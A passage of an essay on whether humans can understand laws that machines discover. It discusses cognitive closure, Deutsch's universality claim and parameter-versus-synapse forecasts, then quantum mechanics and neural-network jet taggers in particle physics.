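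McGinn expects closure because of a conjecture that whenever people understand something, they do so by breaking it into basic elements and working out the laws by which the elements combine. A molecule, for example, is a combination of atoms, and a sentence is a combination of words. McGinn argues that conscious experience is not a combination of brain parts in this sense, and that people will therefore never understand how brains produce it.

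This conjecture is fairly encouraging for physics. McGinn's main example of a closed subject is consciousness. In a passage from *The Mysterious Flame* reproduced in *Colin McGinn on the Grammar of Scientific Explanation*, McGinn suggests that the "grammar" of science fits the physical world and becomes shaky only when people apply it to the mind. A mind of the kind McGinn describes should easily understand the sparse laws that Roberts described, in which particles interact in pairs or with their neighbours. It might not be able to understand a law with a separate number for every possible group among fifty particles.

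Even on consciousness, the support for the conjecture is weak. Pérez argues that McGinn's arguments based on the mind being made of separate modules are inconclusive. Boudry and colleagues say that the conjecture has little to do with current cognitive science, and that McGinn conflates the two kinds of limit. He claims that the correct theory is inaccessible, but much of the evidence is that people feel confused when they think about the problem, and people also feel confused by theories they already have.

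Steven Pinker argues that natural selection favors solving immediate problems with few resources, and that brains use a lot of energy. If our ancestors could survive and have children without understanding the universe, there was no selection pressure for the extra brainpower to understand it.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that intelligence could evolve only in an intelligible world, because a brain uses a lot of energy and must bring benefits that make up for it. But a brain can bring those benefits by making sense of food, weather and other people, so intelligence could have evolved even if quarks were unintelligible.

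Pinker's argument also has a gap, because knowing what a brain evolved for is a poor way to predict what it can learn. Our ancestors had no use for calculus, but people can do it. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago and report that its inhabitants evolved among medium-sized objects at low speeds, in weak gravity, and will therefore never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since.

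When the website Edge asked which scientific ideas were ready for retirement, Rees nominated *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014). Rees accepts that most sciences have a long way to go. In a later essay, quoted in Scientific American, Rees suggests that scientists may first reach their limits with very complex systems such as their own brains. Such a limit would restrict what people can work out about complicated things, but it need not affect their understanding of the basic laws.

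### What nobody can imagine

The physicist David Wolpert (2022) raises a more radical worry than the writers above, who discuss questions that people can ask but perhaps not answer. He asks what people can know about things they cannot even conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot answer questions about physics, but it also has no idea that questions exist, and people may be missing something equally basic.

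Wolpert denies that language and mathematics remove the worry. Wolpert stresses how limited language is, though people tend to marvel at how much they can express in it. Mathematicians write every statement and proof as a finite string of symbols, like a sentence. Mathematics might be as powerful as it seems because reality happens to suit finite strings, or it might seem that powerful because people can notice only the part of reality that suits them. Wolpert also suspects that notebooks and computers may extend the abilities people already have without adding any new kind.

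The worry is very hard to test, because anyone who gave an example of an inconceivable idea would have conceived of it. Wolpert offers only a partial, "sideways" answer. A Santa Fe Institute notice about the popular version of his essay mentions two possible ways around the problem: contact with an alien intelligence, or a "hyper-computer" that investigates what its builders cannot comprehend.

If Wolpert is right about finite strings, the limit applies to today's learned models as much as to people, because a neural network in a computer is a finite string of symbols, and so is everything it produces. A network might find a string too long or too complicated for any person to follow, but the network would still be subject to the limit Wolpert describes. His worry gives some support to premise 2 and almost none to premise 4, since scientists cannot lose accuracy by refusing a model that no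 machine could supply either.

### Adding tools to brains

The usual reply to all these arguments is that scientists do not rely on their brains alone. Vlerick sorts their aids into other people, thinking tools such as logic and mathematics, and physical devices such as notebooks, telescopes and computers. A physicist can combine these aids, using mathematics to design a detector, a computer to process its data, and colleagues to find mistakes.

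Without such aids, people have strong expectations about how objects behave from infancy. Vlerick describes experiments in which psychologists showed three- to eight-month-old infants possible and impossible events. The infants looked longer when one solid object seemed to pass through another, which suggests that they already expected objects to block each other. They also expected objects to move along unbroken paths and to push each other only by touching. Modern physics contradicts some of these expectations, and physicists have learned to work without them.

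Boudry and colleagues conclude that, because the supply of aids is open-ended, the burden of proof lies with those who believe in a fixed limit. To prove that people will never understand something, they would have to show that no combination of aids, including ones not yet invented, could bring people any closer. McGinn would have to know enough about consciousness and the human mind to be sure that the mind is unsuited to understanding consciousness, and it would be odd to know that much about something supposedly beyond understanding.

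This is a strong reply to anyone who says that people *will never* understand some subject. It is much weaker against premise 3, which says only that the best theory *may* be beyond them, and Boudry and colleagues agree that nobody can rule that out. An open-ended supply of tools also doesn't guarantee that people can understand everything. For example, someone who starts at 2 and keeps adding 2 can go on forever without reaching an odd number.

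History gives the optimists better evidence. Boudry and colleagues quote Robert McCauley's observation that people once found it absurd to think that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill people and that solid objects are mostly empty space. Specialists in general relativity report that years of practice give them a feel for curved space-time. Today's strangest theories may also become familiar.

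That is a fair induction, but its sample is biased because it includes only theories that people had managed to find and wanted to teach. Familiarity is also easy to mistake for understanding. Most people who say that tables are mostly empty space are no longer surprised by the idea, but could not explain why a table can still hold up a cup.

### When only a group understands

Boudry and colleagues consider other people the most valuable aid to understanding. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the Higgs boson's discovery, which physicists at the Large Hadron Collider announced in 2012, but the scientific community does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this distributed comprehension. He regards the belief that understanding must be inside one head as a prejudice left over from the ideal of the lone genius.

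De Regt's account also attributes understanding to communities more than to individuals. Lawler asks how many members must have access to an explanation before the community understands. De Regt leaves this open, including whether one physicist would be enough.

How a theory divides among people may matter more than how many people understand it. At the Large Hadron Collider, one group knows the magnets, another the detectors and another the statistics. Each can tell the others what they need to know in a few sentences. If somebody asks what would happen if a magnet ran slightly too weak, the groups can reach a rough answer by passing the question along, without an exact calculation. As a community, they therefore meet a criterion very similar to de Regt's.

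Suppose a theory consists of a million numbers, each of which affects every prediction, and a million people memorise one number each. Together they have stored the whole theory, but they don't understand it. No individual can say what would follow from a change, and the group can find out only by doing the whole calculation. Collaboration therefore helps much more with a long theory that can be divided into parts than with one that can't. Deep networks look more like the second kind, at least until somebody finds parts in them.

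The Higgs boson is also weaker evidence than it seems, because although no individual understands the experiment, individual physicists do understand the theory and teach it to graduate students. Showing that a group can understand a *law* that none of its members understands would take a different example, and Boudry and colleagues do not offer one.

### Deutsch's claim that explanation is universal

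David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found the theory of quantum computing, thinks human understanding has no fixed limit. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues from the theory of computation that a brain can carry out any step a computer can, so it can run any program given enough time and memory. A brain therefore differs from a better thinking machine only in speed and memory, and people can add more of both.

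Rees suggests that other beings might have special mental equipment. Deutsch replies that any such equipment would be a kind of computer, and that people could build a copy and connect it to their brains.

A person can run any program without understanding it. PaLM, a language model Google introduced in 2022, has 540 billion parameters. Producing a single word by hand would require at least one multiplication for each parameter, which would take about 17,000 years at one a second with no breaks. The person would then have the word but no better idea of why the model produced it, and calculating faster wouldn't change that.

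Deutsch's case depends on software as well as hardware. People can create explanations, and Deutsch believes that any mind with this ability can create every explanation there is. The software half of the case remains a conjecture, because nobody has proved a theorem about explanations comparable to the one about computers.

Patel challenges Deutsch's conjecture with the differences between people. In one American survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, which meant that they could not reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asks whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, apart from people with brain damage, they could in principle, but they lack the knowledge and a culture that supplies it. Deutsch compares them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough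 to learn. Patel replies that identical twins raised apart get similar IQ scores, which is hard to explain by culture. Deutsch suggests that researchers may have missed some other cause. The twin data make the strongest form of the conjecture harder to believe, but they do not refute Deutsch, since people may differ in how fast they learn without differing in what they could eventually learn.

Deutsch is more persuasive about animals. Rees compares people with monkeys and Schwartz compares them with cats, and both comparisons assume that understanding comes in levels, with another level above ours. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler in 2021, Deutsch denied that cats are at any of these levels. The biologist Richard Byrne watched wild gorillas that had learned a complicated series of movements for opening a nut. Some had injured a thumb, so one of the movements no longer did anything,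 but they still made it every time. They had copied the movements without knowing what each was for. If animals have no explanations, we can't use the gap between a cat and a physicist to estimate the gap between a physicist and a machine.

The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that evolution should produce a continuum, and that dogs understand human social life quite well. The gorilla example can't settle this, because it shows at most that one species lacks explanations for one task, not that every mind with explanations can understand those of all other such minds.

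Deutsch also argued that believing in a barrier to understanding is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural, since whatever lay beyond it might as well be the work of Zeus. This goes too far, because nobody could predict the whims of Zeus, but a machine could use an incomprehensible law to make predictions that people could check. McGinn's view, for example, is that the causes are natural but humans can't understand them.

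On the podcast, Deutsch makes a milder claim than "universal" suggests. When Cowen said that the distribution of the prime numbers was beyond him, Deutsch answered that nobody fully understands anything. He considers the universe comprehensible in the sense that people can always understand it better. But people could keep making progress with a theory forever and still understand it less well than they need to. And if progress depends on extra hardware in the brain, it doesn't help scientists who have to choose between models now.

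### Counting synapses and parameters

In a 2022 comment, Schwartz quantified the comparison with animals. A honeybee has about 1 billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while a cat has about 10 trillion and a person about 100 trillion. The language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and models of its type had 100 million a few years earlier, so Schwartz estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year. Our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple in size. Schwartz concluded that language models would match humans within a few years and surpass them by the end of the decade.

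At that rate, the models would take a little over two years to grow by a factor of 185, which would give them as many parameters as a person has synapses.

Anna Golubeva, a researcher at the same physics and AI institute as Schwartz, replied within weeks. In *On interpretability in AI*, Golubeva (2022) objects that synapses and parameters are not comparable units. Artificial neurons only loosely resemble biological ones, and Golubeva recalls research that likened a single synapse to an entire multi-layer network, but does not know whether the field accepts it.

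The objection weakens the forecast less than one might expect. If one synapse is worth 1,000 parameters, the target becomes 1,000 times as large, but models that grow tenfold each year reach it only three years later. Humans would stay ahead for long only if a synapse were worth an astronomical number of parameters or the growth stopped.

Golubeva's other objection is that Schwartz assumes capability will keep rising with model size, when it also depends on the quantity and quality of the training data. Schwartz had suggested that machines might generate their own data. In 2022 Golubeva also thought language models were far from writing a coherent scientific paper. Schwartz was the better forecaster on this point, because AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

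But even a perfect forecast of machines' capabilities would not show that people cannot understand what the machines find. Schwartz's own figures show that understanding follows brain size only loosely. A cat has about 10,000 times as many synapses as a honeybee, yet neither can learn any calculus. A person, who can, has only ten times as many as a cat. Most of the difference must come from something other than the number of synapses, whether that is the brain's organisation, language, or the jump that Deutsch believes in. A larger mind may also find shorter theories. If a machine's advantage lies in searching through more possibilities, it could find a law that fits on a page.

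Schwartz has a separate reason for doubting that machines could explain their discoveries. A child and a Nobel laureate have the same kind of brain. Physicists like to say that you don't understand an idea until you can explain it to a child, but a laureate's success in doing so is no evidence that teaching would work between minds that differ much more.

Golubeva answers that people build these machines and can build them to communicate, whereas the cat has no say in how its owner explains things. This doesn't guarantee that the machines will explain things well, because engineers choose a network's size, data and goal, but training sets the parameters that determine its output. Engineers can also train a network to produce explanations, then test whether anybody learns from them.

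## Quantum mechanics as the main example

People who doubt that humans can understand nature usually point to quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light on the scale of atoms. Physicists worked it out in the mid-1920s, and engineers now use it to design computer chips and medical scanners. If people can use the theory without understanding it, it is the example required for premise 2.

### A state and two rules

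The theory describes a system, such as an atom or a photon (a particle of light), by its state. A state is a list of amplitudes, one for each result that a measurement could have. Amplitudes are not probabilities, because they can be negative, and in general they are complex numbers. To get the probability of a result, a physicist squares the size of its amplitude:

P = |ψ|²

While nobody measures the system, its state changes according to the Schrödinger equation:

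iħ dψ/dt = Hψ

Here ψ is the state, ħ is a constant of nature and H represents the system's energy. Under this equation, the state at one moment determines the state at every later moment. Chance enters only through measurement, which gives one result at random and changes the state to match it.

A photon and two mirrors are enough to show how odd this is. A half-silvered mirror reflects half the light that falls on it and lets the rest through, so a photon that meets one can continue along an upper or a lower path. Its state has two amplitudes, (a, b), one for each path. With a suitable arrangement, the mirror changes them to

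((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2)

A photon that starts on the upper path has the state (1, 0). The mirror changes this to (0.71, 0.71), and 0.71² is about a half, so detectors would find the photon on each path half the time. If there are no detectors and the two paths meet at a second mirror of the same kind, the same formula turns (0.71, 0.71) back into (1, 0), so every photon leaves by the upper exit.

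When both paths are open, no photons come out of the lower exit. If each photon took only one path, half of them would come out there, because a photon that reaches the second mirror along a single path is equally likely to leave by either exit. Blocking the lower path absorbs half of the photons, yet a quarter of all the photons now come out of the lower exit. Supposing that the photon splits in two doesn't explain these results either, because detectors on the paths never find half a photon.

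A school pupil could do this arithmetic. What nobody can easily say is what the photon did between the mirrors.

The two rules are also hard to reconcile. A detector consists of atoms, so the Schrödinger equation should apply to it too. But the detector should then end up in a state with one amplitude for having clicked and another for not having clicked, and nobody has ever seen a detector like that. Physicists get the right answer by switching to the probability rule when they make a measurement, but the theory doesn't define a measurement. This is called the measurement problem. Schrödinger illustrated it with a cat in a box with poison that a random quantum event may have released. If the equation applies to everything in the box, the cat's state has one amplitude for being alive and another for being dead.

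### The electron's magnetism

Despite this gap, the theory makes some of the most accurate predictions in science. The most precise test concerns the electron, which behaves like a tiny magnet. In natural units, the Dirac equation gives the magnet a strength of exactly 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, adds a series of small corrections:

g/2 = 1 + C₂(α/π) + C₄(α/π)² + C₆(α/π)³ + …

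The strength of the magnet is g/2. The fine-structure constant, α, is about 1/137 and measures how strongly electrons interact with light. Theorists calculate the numbers C₂, C₄ and so on. C₂ is exactly 1/2, so the first correction alone brings the prediction to 1.001161, which is within two parts in a million of the measured value.

In *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, Fan, Myers and colleagues (2022) measured the strength of the electron's magnetism by suspending a single electron in a magnetic field and cooling it to its lowest quantum states. The electron circles in the field while the axis of its spin turns slightly faster, and the spin axis's rate divided by the circling rate is g/2. They worked without reference to earlier measurements or to the prediction, and found g/2 to be 1.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits.

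A prediction that precise requires five corrections from quantum electrodynamics and tiny contributions from other forces. The fifth correction alone combines 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each of which stands for a long calculation. For years, two independent calculations of about half of these diagrams disagreed. *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment* (Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024) compared the two piece by piece and found no mistake in either program. The difference came from many tiny numerical errors, mostly in the same direction, and it disappeared when the team recalculated 98 integrals more precisely. The work took about 32 million core-hours, or more than 3,600 years on a single processor core.

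The weak point of the comparison is now α, which physicists have to measure separately. The two best measurements, one with caesium atoms and one with rubidium, disagree by more than five standard deviations, so the theory gives two predictions. According to *Probing a Light Scalar Boson with a few-MeV Proton Beam Deep Underground* (2025), the measured strength is about 1.0 parts in a trillion below the caesium prediction and 0.3 parts in a trillion above the rubidium one. Gabrielse and Venanzoni (2025), in *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, conclude that physicists can claim agreement only to about 0.7 parts in a trillion. The disagreement over α was still unresolved in August 2026, when the *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) proposed a third way to measure it.

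An error of 0.7 parts in a trillion in the distance to the Moon would be about a quarter of a millimetre. People can make predictions with quantum theory despite whatever they fail to understand about it.

### Why hidden answers cannot explain it

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a whole class of ordinary explanations for the amplitudes at once. In these explanations, each particle carries hidden properties that settle in advance how it will respond to any measurement, and quantum mechanics gives only probabilities because physicists can't see those properties. Most laboratories use a version of the test that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969.

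A source sends out pairs of photons, one to a laboratory on the left and the other to one on the right. The photons in each pair are entangled, which means they share a single state. In each laboratory, a physicist sets a polariser to one of two angles and records +1 or −1, depending on which way the photon leaves it. The left-hand settings are A and A′, and the right-hand settings are B and B′.

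Suppose that local causes fix the answers in advance. Each pair then carries four numbers, namely its answers to A, A′, B and B′, although the physicists can read only one on each side. Each number is +1 or −1. Combine them as follows:

s = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. So s is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2.

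The physicists cannot calculate s for any one pair, because they see only one of the four products. But if they choose their settings at random, the pairs for which they measure AB are a fair sample of all the pairs, and the same is true of the other three products. They can therefore find the four averages separately and combine them. The average of a product is a correlation, which is 1 if the two answers always agree and −1 if they always disagree.

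Quantum theory gives the correlation for a suitable entangled state as cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the two polarisers. The best choice of settings gives these values:

| Left setting | Right setting | Angle between them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 45° | B = 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.71 |
| A = 45° | B′ = 67.5° | 22.5° | 0.71 |
| A′ = 0° | B = 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.71 |
| A′ = 0° | B′ = 67.5° | 67.5° | −0.71 |

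Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives 2√2, or about 2.83, which is more than hidden answers allow.

The same result can be described as a game. The photons win a round if their answers agree, except when the settings are A′ and B′, when they win if their answers differ. If A matches both B and B′, and A′ matches B, then A′ must also match B′. Prearranged answers can therefore win for at most three of the four combinations, or 75 per cent of rounds. Quantum theory predicts that the photons will win about 85 per cent.

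Experiments agree with quantum theory. In Paris in 1982, Alain Aspect's group obtained 2.70. Their detectors missed most of the photons, so a sceptic could say that the detected photons were unrepresentative. In 2015 a group in Delft removed this objection with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They counted every pair and finished each measurement before light could have travelled from one diamond to the other. They obtained 2.42 ± 0.20 from only 245 pairs. Groups in Vienna and in Boulder, Colorado, soon reported similar tests with much stronger statistics.

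### Which pictures survive

In the Nature feature *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, Gibney (2025) sums up the result as meaning that quantum physics cannot be both realist and local. Here, "realist" means that particles have their properties whether or not anyone measures them, and "local" means that an object is influenced only by its immediate surroundings.

The calculation excludes a specific picture, in which each measurement has one result, causes near each particle determine that result, and the physicists' choice of settings is independent of those causes. It also excludes a version in which each particle carries a set of odds instead of fixed answers, because the total is then an average of cases that each give +2 or −2, so it still cannot exceed 2.

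This rules out less than popular accounts suggest. For example, in the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, a wave guides every particle along a definite path. But the wave connects distant particles instantly, which is hard to reconcile with Einstein's theory of relativity. Spontaneous-collapse theories, which alter the Schrödinger equation so that large objects settle into one definite state by themselves, have a similar difficulty.

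The many-worlds interpretation keeps the equation unchanged and drops the assumption that a measurement has only one result. Every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and no influence has to travel between the laboratories. A few physicists instead deny that the measurement settings are independent of the hidden causes, a view called superdeterminism.

Other physicists do not look for a hidden cause. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, which grew out of the views of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, a particle has no definite properties until someone measures it. Epistemic interpretations treat the quantum state as a summary of what somebody knows or expects, so when a measurement changes the state, only information changes. Both avoid instant influences, but neither explains much about what produces the correlations.

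No one can send a message faster than light in any of these pictures. Each physicist records +1 and −1 equally often, whatever the physicist in the other laboratory does, and the pattern appears only when they compare their results.

### Schrödinger and Heisenberg on pictures

Physicists were arguing about whether they needed pictures decades before Bell's result. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin said the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Heisenberg's first version of quantum mechanics, in 1925, provided no such model. It used tables of numbers to calculate the colour and brightness of the light that atoms give off, without describing the electron's path.

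Schrödinger published his wave equation in 1926 and hoped that the wave was something real, spread out in space. He complained that Heisenberg's theory lacked *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word that can mean either that people can visualise a thing or that they can understand it. Schrödinger thought that the two went together. He wrote that people cannot stop thinking in terms of space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner quote this sentence in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* as one side of a dispute about what kind of understanding physics should aim for. Heisenberg took the other side, and wrote to Wolfgang Pauli that he considered Schrödinger's claims about visualisation rubbish.

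Schrödinger soon showed that the two theories were mathematically equivalent, so no experiment could decide between them. His wave picture also failed by his own standard, because nobody can visualize the wave for two or more electrons any better than a tesseract. The wave for one electron has a value at each point of ordinary space, but the wave for two electrons depends on the positions of both. Specifying those positions takes six numbers, so the wave is in six dimensions, and a wave for ten electrons has thirty dimensions.

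Heisenberg replied in 1927, in the paper that introduced the uncertainty principle. He kept the word *anschaulich* but proposed a new test, under which physicists understand a theory if they can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and know that it contains no contradictions. In *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories*, de Regt (2001) based his criterion of intelligibility on this proposal and concluded that a theory can be intelligible even if nobody can visualise it in space and time. In *Visualization as a tool for understanding*, de Regt (2014) added that pictures are an effective tool for understanding but not necessary for it.

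Quantum mechanics does well on the Heisenberg test. If someone shrinks a box that holds a trapped electron, a physicist can see at once that the electron's lowest energy will rise, because a wave must have a shorter wavelength to fit into less space, and a shorter wavelength means more energy. Halving the width of the box quadruples the energy. The same reasoning explains why tiny crystals called quantum dots glow bluer the smaller they are. The physicist can use this picture without believing that the electron is literally a wave.

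Physicists who rely on Heisenberg's test can be wrong, because experiments can show that the consequences they expect do not occur. A feeling of having understood is much harder to check. This is one reply to the objection that the test must be too easy because Heisenberg devised it to defend his own theory, quantum mechanics, which passes it easily.

### Feynman's remark

Richard Feynman, whose diagrams physicists use to calculate the electron's magnetism, said in a 1964 lecture at Cornell University, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." The remark, later published in *The Character of Physical Law*, is the most famous statement of that view.

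Feynman had just been talking about relativity, which newspapers once reported only twelve people understood. He did not believe that had ever been true, because many people understood the theory in some way once they had read Einstein's paper. He thought quantum mechanics was different, and advised his listeners to relax and enjoy it without feeling that they had to understand it "in terms of some model". He told them to avoid asking how nature could be like that, because nobody knew and the question would lead them nowhere.

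Feynman then explained what happens when electrons pass through two holes, which raises the same puzzle as the photon and the mirrors. He expected a general audience to follow which results occur and how to calculate them. So his remark means that nobody has a familiar mechanism to explain the rules. It is compatible with people learning the rules and predicting their consequences, both of which Feynman did better than almost anyone. Kelvin would have called the lack of a mechanism a failure to understand, but Heisenberg would not have.

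### What physicists think the theory means

In 2025, a hundred years after Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics, Nature asked physicists what they think lies behind the mathematics. It contacted 15,582 of them and 1,101 replied, according to Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025).

The Copenhagen interpretation came first with 36 per cent of respondents, followed by epistemic views with 17 per cent and many worlds with 15 per cent. Only 24 per cent were confident their choice was correct. The others considered it adequate, a useful tool in some situations, or merely the best they knew of.

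Answers to more specific questions were just as divided. Gibney reports that 36 per cent took the wavefunction, the mathematical form of the state, to represent something real, while 47 per cent called it a tool for making predictions. Forty-five per cent said there is a boundary between quantum and ordinary objects, and the same share said there is not. Nature also asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits in a version of Feynman's experiment. *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, in Scientific American, reports that 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no and 48 per cent said the question has no meaning.

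Some respondents may not have thought much about their choice. Of those who chose Copenhagen, 29 per cent said the wavefunction is real, which fits poorly with the usual account of that view. Among researchers who had worked on the foundations of quantum theory or in philosophy, only 20 per cent chose Copenhagen.

Only 7 per cent of the people contacted for the survey replied, and people who care about the question were probably more likely to reply. Nature later admitted that it had wrongly grouped many worlds with another view, consistent histories. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, told Gizmodo that some of the categories were misleading and invited contradictory answers.

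Copenhagen also came first in a newer survey, but many worlds was the most popular of the other named views, ahead of the epistemic option. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 replies to a questionnaire that Physics Magazine posted online in the summer of 2025. Anyone could fill it in, so it is not a random sample either.

| View | Gibney | Afshordi and colleagues |
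|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | 35.7% |
| Epistemic | 17% | 9.2% (QBism only) |
| Many worlds | 15% | 11.0% |
| Pilot wave | 7% | 5.8% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | 6.5% |

QBism is an epistemic view on which the quantum state expresses one person's beliefs. In the Physics Magazine survey, 13.4 per cent of respondents had no opinion, more than chose the many-worlds interpretation.

Indifference may be even more common. In a 2016 poll of 149 physicists at eight universities, 36 per cent had no preferred interpretation, according to *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025). Among conference participants who answered the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 33 per cent had no opinion and 28 per cent chose the Copenhagen interpretation. In Nature's survey, fewer than 10 per cent declined to express a view, but CERN Courier's *The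 measurement problem, measured* (2025) suggests that physicists with no interest in the question may not have answered.

The polls also do not show physicists converging. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) cites a 1997 workshop poll in which 27 per cent of 48 participants chose Copenhagen and 17 per cent chose many worlds. The samples differ too much to reveal a trend, but no view has won a majority in any of the larger polls.

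### Whether people have failed to understand it

People discovered quantum mechanics, teach it to undergraduates, and use it to predict the electron's magnetic moment to about one part in a trillion. They clearly have representational access to the quantum world, but they lack imaginative understanding of it. The example shows that people can discover and use a theory they don't grasp intuitively.

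Boudry and colleagues turn this into a dilemma for philosophers who believe in cognitive closure. If McGinn and Chomsky say that human minds are closed to the quantum world, then closure still allows people to produce an extremely accurate theory, and it is much less serious than it sounds. If they say that human minds are open to it, then bewilderment is weak evidence of closure, because quantum mechanics bewilders people too.

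Quantum mechanics also gives premise 4 little support, because a demand for interpretable models would not have excluded it. If scientists had been allowed to use only theories they could picture, they would have had to reject quantum mechanics, and physics would have lost a great deal.

Boudry and colleagues also use quantum mechanics as their case study of how scientists get past the limits of an unaided brain. Physicists do become familiar with it. Students begin with an electron in a box, then study a single atom, and learn where the analogy with water waves works and where it fails. Eventually they can often guess an answer before they calculate it. Robert McCauley, quoted in The Next Web (2019), says that ideas such as the moving Earth were once as contrary to common sense as anything in quantum mechanics.

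But quantum mechanics is a harder case than the moving Earth. Everyday comparisons, such as a passenger who feels no motion on a smooth train, could help people get used to a moving Earth. The Bell tests show that no comparison with ordinary local causes can do the same for entangled photons. Practice hasn't produced agreement either. When CERN Courier broke down Nature's results by career stage, opinions varied widely at every stage, even among physicists with decades of experience.

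A critic can say this disagreement is itself a failure of understanding. If experts make the same calculations but cannot agree whether the wavefunction is real or whether a measurement has one result, they don't know what their theory implies about the world. Many physicists would sympathise. In Nature's survey, 86 per cent thought it valuable to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation of the mathematics, and the physicist Carlton Caves called it embarrassing to have no story to tell people about what reality is.

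Physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics has a measurement problem. In *Three questions on the future of quantum science and technology* (2026), Vlatko Vedral argues that it does not, because the theory applies to the measuring apparatus as well as to whatever it measures. Another contributor calls the rule for collapse ill-defined.

The critic is right that physicists have left an important question unanswered, but physicists can understand the proposed answers. A newcomer can learn in a few minutes what the many-worlds and pilot-wave views say, even if both seem incredible. Physicists cannot settle on one answer because nearly all the proposals lead to the same predictions. The main exceptions are the spontaneous-collapse theories, which predict small departures from the Schrödinger equation that no experiment has found. A machine with the same data would have the same difficulty,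 however intelligent it was.

There might be a better interpretation that no human can think of. Robert Spekkens, who studies the foundations of quantum theory, expects the correct one to be recognizable because it will make more sense than any before it. If only a machine could understand it, people would miss something they badly want, but they would lose no accuracy as long as it made the same predictions as the theory they already have.

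The disagreement could limit accuracy in a less direct way. Quantum mechanics does not describe gravity, and three-quarters of Nature's respondents expect a more complete theory to replace it. The physicist Sean Carroll told Gizmodo that physicists could reasonably ignore what the theory means if they thought it was final and left no outstanding puzzles, but nobody thinks that. An interpretation can suggest which parts of a theory to keep and which to change, so physicists who don't know what quantum mechanics means may take longer to find its successor. Nobody has shown that this is happening. If it is, physicists have a practical reason to keep trying to understand the theory themselves. That would be hard to reconcile with Schwartz's suggestion that they may have to be content with a machine that understands it for them.

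## What neural networks detect in particle collisions that physicists' measures miss

Schwartz's evidence that machines find things in nature that people can't comes from particle physics. Neural networks trained on raw collision data sort the debris better than the measures physicists designed for the job. Quantum mechanics can't support the same claim, because people discovered it themselves.

### Sorting jets by what started them

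Each quark or gluon that flies out of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider turns into a jet, a narrow spray of tens of particles, before it reaches a detector. Physicists use programs called taggers to work out what started each jet. They call the jets they are looking for signal and all the others background.

A bottom quark typically travels about half a millimetre before it decays, so some of the tracks in its jet start away from the collision point. A traditional tagger measures a few observables, such as the distances between tracks and the number of decay products, and uses a small network or a set of decision trees to combine them. Newer taggers feed all the measured tracks into a deep network, and training determines which features the network uses.

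Schwartz gives round figures for taggers set to keep half of the bottom jets. Traditional taggers let through one background jet in 1,000, and newer ones let through one in 2,000. Suppose the data contain a million background jets and 10,000 bottom jets. Both taggers keep 5,000 bottom jets, but the traditional one also lets through 1,000 background jets and the newer one only 500, so the share of kept jets that are bottom jets rises from 83 to 91 per cent. Experimenters value that improvement highly, but the traditional tagger already rejected 99.9 per cent of the background.

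The top quark, the heaviest known particle, decays almost at once into a bottom quark and a W boson. The W boson usually decays into two more quarks. If the top quark was moving fast, all three quarks end up in one jet, so physicists look for a jet with three dense prongs and the mass of a top quark. Background jets can outnumber top jets by 10,000 to one.

In a 2019 comparison of top taggers, networks trained on raw data clearly beat the traditional methods. One network had 1.5 million parameters, and another did about as well with 34,000 because its designers had arranged the particles in a branching tree that resembles the way a jet forms. Schwartz thought this gave some hope that physical insight was still useful. Measured by description length, the smaller network is much simpler, although nobody can understand it by reading its 34,000 parameters either.

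By 2022 Schwartz was less hopeful, claiming that networks always outperform the observables people extract from them and predicting that the gap "will only increase with time". A single counterexample would refute the claim.

### Turning a network into seven observables

*Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson, 2020) had already provided a good candidate for a counterexample. It studied a related task, telling the jets of W bosons from ordinary jets, and compared two networks. One treats each jet as a 32-by-32 image, and the other combines six standard observables, including the jet's mass, into one score. Given a random W jet and a random ordinary jet, the image network scored the W jet higher 95.31 per cent of the time, and the network using the six observables did so 95.04 per cent of the time.

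To find what the observables were missing, the researchers collected pairs that the two taggers ranked in opposite orders. They then searched 7,545 candidate observables for the one whose ordering of those pairs best matched the image network's. Adding it as a seventh observable raised the score to 95.28 per cent, matching the network's within the uncertainties. If a gap had remained, they could have repeated the search on the pairs that the taggers still ranked differently.

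The seventh observable is a sum over every choice of four cells in the image:

Σ z_a² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad)

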